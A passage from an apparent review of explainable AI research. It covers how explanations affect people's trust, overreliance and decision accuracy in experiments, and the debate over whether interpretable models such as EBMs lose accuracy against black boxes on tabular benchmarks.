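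People may also benefit from an explanation they find hard to follow. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications with no AI advice, advice alone, or advice with one of four kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, but these explanations made their decisions more accurate. These explanations also reduced cognitive load when the advice was right. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy compared with the other forms of AI help.

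Different forms of explanation can fill each other's gaps. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a system that checks a claim against evidence. Highlighting single words can show that a person's name mattered, but not that the name in the claim matched the name in the evidence. An explanation that links the two words can show this. Sun argues that no single form is enough for every task. But each additional form adds more to read, so offering several at once could bring back the problem of overload.

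It is less clear which people benefit most. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people who enjoy demanding thought and people who do not. The evidence on experience is mixed. In the 2020 survey, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model based on nonsensical charts, but in the 2024 experiment, experience did not protect practitioners from settling for wrong answers. Experience may affect how people use explanations more than how much they gain from them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, found that curiosity drove novices' use of interpretability tools, while experts were concerned with efficiency and caution.

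## Trust and reliance on right and wrong answers

An explanation can change how readily people follow a system's advice even if they understand the system no better than before. Abedin's category of confidence covers both trust and reliance, which researchers now measure separately. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of taking its advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance does not simply rise with trust, since people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a loan officer with a long queue of applications may accept scores they doubt.

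### Four possible outcomes

A system's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate overreliance with the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Underreliance gets less attention but also causes errors. People may reject good advice because they overestimate their own ability or have seen the system make mistakes. The table works best for questions with a clear answer. A chatbot's advice about a career or a relationship may be partly right, or there may be no agreed way to judge it.

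A person who agrees with an AI system might have made the same decision alone, so agreement does not prove that the system influenced them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance. In 20 of them, participants made a decision before they saw the advice and could then revise it. This design lets researchers count how often people give up a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

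### The effect of explanations on trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Atf and Lewis also give the figure as 0.194 and call it both "weak" and "moderate", but by the thresholds they use, anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. Squaring 0.196 shows that differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

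Results also varied widely around this average, and about 78% of that variation was more than chance would produce. The spread that Atf and Lewis estimate suggests that the true correlation is between 0.01 and 0.38 in most settings, so an explanation might do almost nothing for trust in one setting and raise it a fair amount in another.

Even the average warrants caution. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies, yet they count 30 studies that measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. The meta-analysis also does not separate deserved from undeserved trust, so an explanation that made people trust a poor system would strengthen the correlation.

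Trust can depend more on who people believe made a system than on how it is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to the residents' trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit.

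Explanations can also reduce trust. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who point out that interpretable models "could also engender distrust" because they let users judge whether a model deserves trust. Suppose the loan officer learns that the bank's score takes no account of savings. The officer then has good reason to doubt the score of an applicant with large savings and a low income. But if the officer starts to doubt every score, they will also reject good advice about applicants with no savings, so the same disclosure prevents some overreliance and causes some underreliance.

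### Why people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation

Explanations are meant to help people notice faulty reasoning and reject the advice, but checking them takes effort, which people tend to avoid. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people instead form a general impression of how competent a system is and use it to decide when to follow the advice. An explanation can improve this impression regardless of its content.

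Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people may pay little attention to explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with a system's suggestion. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw this explanation failed the check. It came in an easy case where the system agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. In general, they spent about half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

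When the system disagreed, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But this ability almost disappeared among people with no experience of AI who saw explanations written as text. They switched 76.7% of the time when the system was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this comparison or test it statistically, so it is only suggestive.

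### The used-car experiment

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked each of 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices in 16 used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. A language model gave its own verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right in exactly 75% of cases. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation of the verdict.

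| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | +4.7 points |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 points |

The increase in acceptance of right advice was statistically significant, but the fall in rejection of wrong advice was not. Overall, the share of correct decisions was 2.9 percentage points higher among participants with explanations.

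Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of explanations on acceptance of right advice and their effect on acceptance of wrong advice, so the results do not show that explanations helped people to recognise good advice. The results are also compatible with people simply agreeing more often with a system that was usually right.

Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of all decisions, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. Even the most accurate group, who saw the most information, made only 66.9% of their decisions correctly. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the advice.

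### How accuracy can rise without better error detection

The effect on average accuracy depends on how often the system is right. If it is right in a share p of cases, explanations add 4.7 correct decisions per 100 cases of right advice and remove 2.3 per 100 cases of wrong advice. The overall change in percentage points is:

change = 4.7p − 2.3(1 − p) = 7.0p − 2.3

At the experiment's own value of p = 0.75, this gives 2.95 points, which matches the measured gain apart from rounding. Other values give different results:

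| Share of advice that is right | Gain on right advice | Loss on wrong advice | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 | +4.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 |

The gain and the loss cancel out when p is 2.3 ÷ 7.0, or about 0.33, which means the system is right a third of the time. With two possible answers, a coin toss is right half the time. On these figures, explanations would therefore raise average accuracy for any system more accurate than a coin toss, although people got no better at spotting its errors.

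The calculation assumes only two options, so rejecting right advice is always an error and rejecting wrong advice always gives the correct answer. It also assumes that people would respond to explanations the same way if the system were more or less accurate, which the experiment did not test. Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they had little chance to adjust to the system's accuracy.

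The formula also treats the small drop of 2.3 points as exact, but judging by the experiment's margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 8 or 9 points to a rise of about 4. The break-even point would be about 0.64 with the largest drop in that range, while explanations would help at every level of accuracy if there were no drop.

Finally, the formula weights every error equally. For a bank, lending to someone who doesn't repay may cost far more than turning away someone who would have repaid. If accepting wrong advice costs five times as much as rejecting right advice, the break-even point rises to about 0.71. A bank whose system was right 65% of the time would then lose money by adding explanations, even though its staff would make more correct decisions.

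Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further verdicts from the same model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, almost the same gain as with explanations. But it reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop. By the same arithmetic, the break-even point is about 0.55, so this kind of disclosure could reduce accuracy if a system were only slightly better than chance.

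The effect appeared only when the two extra verdicts agreed. When they did, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had made the model right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right. Participants may have treated agreement as confirmation from two independent sources, although both verdicts came from one model. Disagreement, which might have served as a warning, made no difference to their decisions.

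### Persuasive explanations from language models

Language models can make an explanation more persuasive without making the prediction more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by asking 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Three groups also saw explanations, which were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on the group. Each explanation argued for the model's actual prediction, so the experiment did not cover deliberately misleading explanations.

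Accuracy was about the same in every group, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and the somewhat persuasive ones had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance declined with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. This group also took longest to decide after the explanation finished appearing on the screen.

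More reliance on a model that is usually right might be expected to improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues looked for a reason and found that acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as acceptance of right ones in some groups. If acceptance of both rises by the same number of points, a, accuracy changes by:

ap − a(1 − p) = a(2p − 1)

If a model is right 70% of the time, a 5-point rise in acceptance adds only 2 points to accuracy. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their experiment could reliably detect an overall effect only if it was at least 3.7 points, so although they measured no gain in accuracy, there may have been a small one. Their result is not evidence that the explanations helped people judge the predictions, even though participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

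*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two-sided effect in a tutoring experiment. Ninety-five people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with help from a language model that was right 80% of the time. Showing the model's written reasoning increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but did not significantly change accuracy. When the model was wrong, the trained tutors erred in 66% of cases if they saw only its verdict and in 75% if they also saw its reasoning. They misjudged about 52% of such cases without any AI help, so the model did not cause all of these errors.

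Tutors also spent longer on each judgement when they saw explanations, going from about 6 seconds with the verdict alone to 10 seconds with written reasoning. Judgements took just as long when the relevant words were highlighted, but highlighting did not increase overreliance. Expertise did not clearly help either. The tutors overrelied less than the other participants, but they also rejected more right advice and were less accurate overall (71% compared with 75%).

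### Explanations that make checking easy

In some experiments, explanations have made people better at rejecting wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. Earlier experiments had often used explanations that took about as much work to check as doing the task. For example, to check a written argument about a passage, people had to read both the argument and the passage. In such cases, people might as well do the task themselves or accept the answer.

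Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies in which 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups it also highlighted its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it.

The highlighted route did not measurably change overreliance in small or medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Solving a maze of that size without help takes a lot of work, so the highlighted route saved more effort than it did in the smaller mazes.

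The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants received the route as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list held the same information as the line, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step. It did not reduce overreliance compared with a suggestion alone. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. That group is too small to show that overreliance would disappear in general.

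Participants also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This supports the view that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, which people can change when more is at stake.

Maze explanations are unusual because they contain everything needed to check the answer. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. Few explanations of a loan decision can be checked this way. A feature attribution can show that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 1.2, but not whether the applicant would repay the loan. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations in the used-car experiment also described how the model had reached its verdict without giving participants new evidence about the car. An explanation that points to something people can check, such as a misread figure on a payslip,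 should be more like the maze explanations.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to leave the explanation as it is and change how people meet it. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses make doctors think before they settle on a diagnosis. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI with 75% accuracy gave suggestions and explanations. The researchers tried three ways of making people think:

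- Participants made their own decision before they saw the suggestion.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The table compares these designs with ordinary explanations, which appeared immediately, and with no AI help. It covers only the meals where the AI was wrong about the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
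|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% with ordinary explanations. Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People rejected more bad advice but apparently made less use of good advice, the reverse of the result in the used-car experiment.

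Participants were also less satisfied with the forcing designs, which they rated as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The forcing designs mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought, who were also the ones who disliked them. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. A company that chose the design its users preferred could therefore end up with more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where a system predicts that it will improve the decision.

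### Later evidence on remedies

The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026 broadly support both approaches. The review lists cognitive forcing and changing the effort of checking among the methods that improved reliance, while explanations based on examples or on the importance of inputs are listed as having no effect. But each of these findings depends on only a few studies. Of the 22 experiments, 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI.

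The evidence on other remedies conflicts. Raees and Papangelis count second opinions among the methods that helped, but Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with the first made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Showing a system's uncertainty had no effect in the review, but Marusich and colleagues report that it improved decisions in their earlier work. To improve decisions, a warning has to appear more often when the system is wrong, because one that appears equally often beside right and wrong advice can only make people more cautious about both.

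Marusich and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues on advice from language models about logic questions. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve reliance, while other methods reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. Asking people to decide first may also have a drawback. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it when the system disagreed. Keeping that choice protects them from bad advice only if it was right.

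## Accuracy and the quality of decisions

The claim that explainability reduces performance can mean that making a model interpretable lowers its accuracy, or that showing people explanations makes their decisions worse. These two claims need separate evidence. A bank could replace its black-box model with a readable formula that makes more errors, and its loan officers might still make better decisions because they notice when the formula is wrong. Or the bank could keep the black box and add post-hoc explanations, which would leave the model's accuracy unchanged but may not help the officers.

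### The case for a trade-off

Martens and colleagues trace the term "XAI" to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. David Gunning and David Aha's 2019 description of the programme starts from a tension between performance and explainability. Deep neural networks tend to be the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. The programme aimed to make models more explainable without losing much performance. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew what they call a tentative curve of this trade-off and marked the area where they expect explanation methods to improve it.

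The reasoning behind the curve is that a readable model can represent fewer patterns. The loan formula subtracts 0.8 for every missed payment, whoever the applicant is. If missed payments predict trouble only for people who also have a low income and high debt ratio, the formula cannot represent that pattern, but a large neural network can learn it from enough examples.

*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, accepts the trade-off, but with conditions. According to the survey, more complex models can be more accurate if the true relationship is complex, the data cover a wide range of values and there are enough data to fit such a model.

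### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

Cynthia Rudin and colleagues go further in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), arguing that the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model is a false one. They argue that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data (data in rows and columns), such as loan applications. They also discuss a popular thought experiment in which a patient must choose between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human. They reply that building an interpretable robot surgeon would remove the dilemma. Their reply shows that the choice isn't logically necessary, but not that anyone can build such a robot.

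Developers rarely fit a model only once. They look at the results, correct the data and try again, and Rudin and colleagues also expect both accuracy and interpretability to improve in the process. A readable model should help because its faults are visible, but developers still have to notice them, and most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed did not.

The idea of the Rashomon set explains why a simple model might match a complex one. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and let L* be the lowest error that any model under consideration achieves. For a chosen tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model for which:

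L(f) ≤ L* + ε

Suppose the best lending model misclassifies 20% of applicants and the bank will tolerate one more percentage point of error. The set of acceptable models then contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%. One might rely mostly on missed payments and another on debt ratio and savings.

The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 simple models and each has the same independent probability q of being accurate enough to belong to the set. The probability that at least one belongs is:

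1 − (1 − q)^1000

This is about 10% if q is 0.0001, 63% if q is 0.001 and almost 100% if q is 0.01. Similar models make similar errors, so real models are not independent and these figures show only the direction of the effect.

A large Rashomon set is plausible in lending because repayment depends partly on later events, such as illness or job loss, that no application form records. Neither a simple nor a complex model can predict these events from the form, so the complex model has less room to be more accurate.

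On this argument, a simple, accurate model is more likely to exist but not guaranteed, and developers still have to find it. The tolerance also matters, because for a bank with 100,000 applicants, a loss of one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more misjudged people.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Tests on tabular data often use generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input:

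score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(missed payments)

The loan formula is the simplest case, in which every effect is a straight line. Effects can also be curves, so an extra €1,000 of income can matter more for a poor applicant than for a rich one. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used model of this kind, can also include effects of pairs of inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

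Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for such data. The most accurate model may still be a black box, however.

A larger benchmark, TabArena, gives an idea of the size of the gap. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They measure how far a model's error is above that of the best model on the same dataset, and average the result over all datasets:

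gap = (model's error − best model's error) ÷ model's error × 100%

The table shows their results beside an October 2026 leaderboard for the same 51 datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published the leaderboard in *TabAbax*, along with a new model of their own. A smaller gap is better.

| Model | Kind | Gap, 2025 | Gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Interpretable | 30.6% | 33.8% |
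| EBM | Interpretable | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | Black box: many decision trees combined | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| RealMLP | Black box: neural network | 6.4% | 15.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Black box: foundation model | – | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Black box: foundation model | – | 3.3% |

The figures for the first four models are for their strongest versions, which combine several settings. Their gaps grew between 2025 and 2026 because better competitors, called tabular foundation models, joined the comparison, so figures are comparable only within a column. Developers train a tabular foundation model once on many datasets, often artificial ones. It can then make predictions for a new dataset from labelled examples without further training.

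For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures how often a model ranks a pair of cases, such as one borrower who repaid and one who did not, in the wrong order. If the best model for a dataset got 10% of pairs wrong, the 2026 gaps would correspond to about 10.3% for LimiX-2, 12.1% for LightGBM, 12.6% for EBM and 15.1% for a linear model. A bank that switched to an EBM would make about half an error more per 100 pairs if it had been using LightGBM, and more than two more if it had been using LimiX-2. These figures apply an average over very different datasets to a single dataset, so the loss of accuracy for a particular bank could be larger or smaller.

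These results fit Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion, but not the stronger claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. In the 2025 results, versions of EBM had the lowest error on two of the 51 datasets. In 2026, the strongest version of EBM was still slightly ahead of LightGBM with default settings, which had a gap of 21.3%. But the best black boxes have improved considerably since Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021, and the most accurate interpretable model on the leaderboard is now well behind them.

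The interpretability of an EBM is also debatable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the shapes it learns for pairs of inputs are too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or check against their knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative allows only one simple shape for each pair, a smooth hill that can be steeper on one side. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. Koike also found a trade-off between accuracy and the number of components a person has to inspect, so a milder form of the conflict persists even among models considered interpretable.

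### The cost in computation and development time

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. They describe an "interpretability tax" in the form of computing time. One method, which searches for the smallest decision tree that is still accurate, took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree-building. Its trees were much smaller but very slightly less accurate. This is relevant to the Rashomon set because a simple and accurate tree may exist but take a long search to find.

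Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among most of the methods when the task was to predict a category. EBM had a slight lead, one simple method did badly and the rest overlapped. A large Rashomon set would produce this pattern, although they did not measure one. The methods differed clearly when the task was to predict a number. EBM did best, and a method that searches for a short formula was not significantly worse.

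Interpretable models can be faster to train than some black boxes. In tests by Erickson and colleagues, tuning took 417 seconds per 1,000 rows of data for LightGBM, 1,332 for EBM and 6,565 for RealMLP, all on the same type of processor. EBM may have had a small advantage because the researchers did not enforce their time limit on it. With default settings, EBM took only 4.7 seconds, and its gap rose from 14.4% to 16.0%. A single tuned EBM made predictions faster than a single tuned LightGBM model.

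Foundation models change this comparison. Cheng and colleagues needed roughly 2,700 to 3,500 hours of graphics-processor time to train theirs, but a bank that uses the model doesn't have to train it again. The black box may then be the quickest option for the bank's developers as well as the most accurate. None of these figures include staff time. Checking each of an EBM's curves or testing a black box that nobody can read could take longer than the computation.

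### Images and language

Interpretable models do well on tabular data partly because the inputs already mean something to people. A single pixel, unlike a debt ratio, is not informative by itself, so an image model has to build useful features before it can classify anything. Rudin and colleagues nevertheless cite several interpretable neural networks for images, published between 2018 and 2020, that they say lose no accuracy. Some compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. Others first detect named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and base their answer on those.

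Such networks are interpretable in a weaker sense than a scoring rule. A person can follow the last step, from the wing colour to the species, but a deep network still detects the colour, and its parameters are as hard to read as any other network's. If the network mistakes a shadow for a dark wing, the explanation will show that it detected a dark wing but not why. The claim that accuracy and interpretability are compatible is therefore more limited for images than for tables.

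For language, the difference between readable models and the best ones is much larger. A model that adds up a weight for each word is easy to read and can sort reviews into positive and negative. But it cannot write a reply, and it ignores word order, so it gives "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" the same score. Large language models can take word order into account and write replies, but nobody can read them in the same way.

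A bank can sometimes avoid choosing between a black-box model and a readable formula by using each for part of the work. A language model could extract the income and debts from an applicant's letter, and the loan formula could then calculate the score. The decision rule would be readable, and an officer could check the extracted figures against the letter. This works only if the relevant information fits into a few named inputs.

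### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Many people use a system's output as advice, so the quality of their decisions matters most. Individual experiments conflict on whether explanations help. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which scored decisions as right or wrong. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because practice with one could affect their results with the next.

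The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary around the average. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 means five more correct decisions per 100. An SMD of 0 means no difference. The last column of the table expresses the SMD in another way, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

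| AI with explanations compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average person with explanations outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 70% |
| AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 54% |

The last column would show 50% if there were no effect. People with AI advice and explanations clearly did better than people without support, but most of this benefit seems to come from the advice. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations added less than one correct decision per 100. The two rows draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of what the advice contributed.

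The small effect of explanations may be overestimated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Some studies did not say how they had assigned people to groups, and others dropped participants afterwards or could have selected which results to report. In the comparison with AI alone, the SMD was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with an intermediate risk, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The low-risk result is not statistically significant. Haag calls the intermediate result significant, although its confidence interval, from −0.04 to 0.25, includes zero. Only four studies had a high risk, but without them the overall SMD falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

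This pattern did not appear in the comparison with no support, where studies with a low risk of bias found a larger benefit than those that raised some concerns (0.62 compared with 0.37), though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that AI advice helps is therefore more reliable than the evidence that explaining that advice helps.

Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. The SMD compared with AI alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the effect of feature attributions was significant, but this does not show that they work better than the others, because the estimates for the other two types are much less precise. The true value for counterfactuals could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.21.

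Such rankings are unstable. An earlier version of the analysis, Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 14 papers and estimated an effect of 0.17 for counterfactuals and 0.06 for feature attributions. The order reversed when the 2026 version added more studies. The overall effect of explanations was 0.09 in both versions, but it became statistically significant in 2026 because the additional data made the estimate more precise.

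Haag explains the lack of a difference in terms of cognitive fit. A counterfactual may suit an applicant who wants to know what to change but slow down an officer who only has to approve or refuse the application.

### An earlier meta-analysis

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reached similar averages from only nine articles. They found an SMD of 0.59 for AI with explanations against no support, and a non-significant 0.07 against AI without explanations. Because the two analyses share some studies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also treat confidence ratings, such as "80% sure", differently. Schemmer and colleagues count them as explanations, while Haag allows them in the group that receives AI without explanations.

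Schemmer and colleagues estimate that, compared with AI alone, the true effect of explanations in a new setting would lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations could therefore help a lot in some settings and do real harm in others, even with an average effect near zero. The largest benefit they recorded, 1.36, came from a test in which only 15 people saw explanations, so part of this spread may come from small samples. Haag likewise found that a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies.

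They also found that AI with explanations helped people much more with text than with tabular data. Compared with no support, the SMD was 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables. The result for tables may be a poor guide for banks, because all eight tabular comparisons come from two articles, and seven of them concern whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth, in which people predicted incomes, showed a clear benefit of 0.78. The low average may reflect the difficulty of predicting crime more than the use of tables.

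### What the two answers mean for the cost of explainability

If a bank wants an interpretable model, how much accuracy it gives up depends on the model it would otherwise use. On tabular data, interpretable models are on average slightly less accurate than established black boxes such as LightGBM, and the gap is larger with the newest foundation models. For tasks that need fluent language, a readable scoring rule can't replace a black box. The bank can measure its own loss of accuracy by training both kinds of model on its past loans and comparing their errors on loans not used in training.

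How much this loss of accuracy affects the final decisions depends on how people use the system's advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who were given explanations accepted 74.6% of correct advice and rejected 37.7% of wrong advice. If these rates held, each percentage point of accuracy that the system lost would lower the accuracy of their decisions by only about 0.37 points, because they would reject some of the new wrong advice and would have rejected some of the correct advice it replaced. If a bank let its system decide alone, the accuracy of its decisions would fall by the full percentage point.

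A post-hoc explanation does not make the model less accurate, and Haag found no sign that it makes people's decisions worse on average. A bank that wants applicants to be able to contest a refusal can therefore add explanations without expecting its officers to become less accurate. But it has little reason to expect better decisions either, so it should not count on a gain in accuracy to cover the cost of the explanations.

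Haag's meta-analysis cannot show whether people decide better with an interpretable model than with an explained black box, because most of the studies used post-hoc explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested an interpretable model, and people who could see its weights were worse at correcting its estimate for an unusual apartment. Haag suggests comparing the two approaches directly as more experiments with interpretable models appear. The meta-analysis also covers only the accuracy of decisions and leaves out experiments that gave explanations after a task to help with the next one. Its results would therefore not show whether an officer worked more slowly with explanations, or learned from them and judged later applications better.

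## Simple explanations and what they leave out

People can use a post-hoc explanation of a large model only if it is much shorter than the model. The explanation therefore has to leave something out, and a reader who does not know what is missing can draw a false conclusion from a true statement.

Suppose the bank revises its lending formula so that missed payments count double when the debt ratio is above 0.5:

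z = 1 + 0.04 × income − 3 × debt ratio − c × missed payments

Here c is 1.6 if the debt ratio is above 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. The refused applicant, with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 0.6 and 2 missed payments, now scores 1 + 1.2 − 1.8 − 3.2 = −2.8.

According to a local explanation of this decision, each missed payment subtracts 1.6 points. That figure is correct for the refused applicant, and the explanation only omits how missed payments affect other applicants. The figure becomes wrong when a loan officer applies it to someone with a debt ratio of 0.3, who loses 0.8 points per missed payment.

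The omission can also mislead the refused applicant. Given the weight of 3 on the debt ratio, the applicant might expect that cutting the ratio from 0.6 to 0.5 would add 0.3 points. It would actually add 1.9, because each missed payment would then subtract half as many points. The bank could fix the explanation by adding "while your debt ratio is above 0.5", but only because its formula has a single exception, whereas a large neural network may have millions.

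### How short a complete explanation can be

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model that imitates the original. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a model's behaviour. Any explanation shorter than that program must therefore give a different output from the model for at least one input. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited region of inputs, such as applicants with high debt.

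A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 billion bytes. If someone managed to describe its behaviour in a thousandth of that space, the description would still run to 2 million characters, or about 1,000 pages. It might also be unreadable, since the shortest program for a task is often cryptic.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the argument. They prove that, apart from small terms:

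prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task

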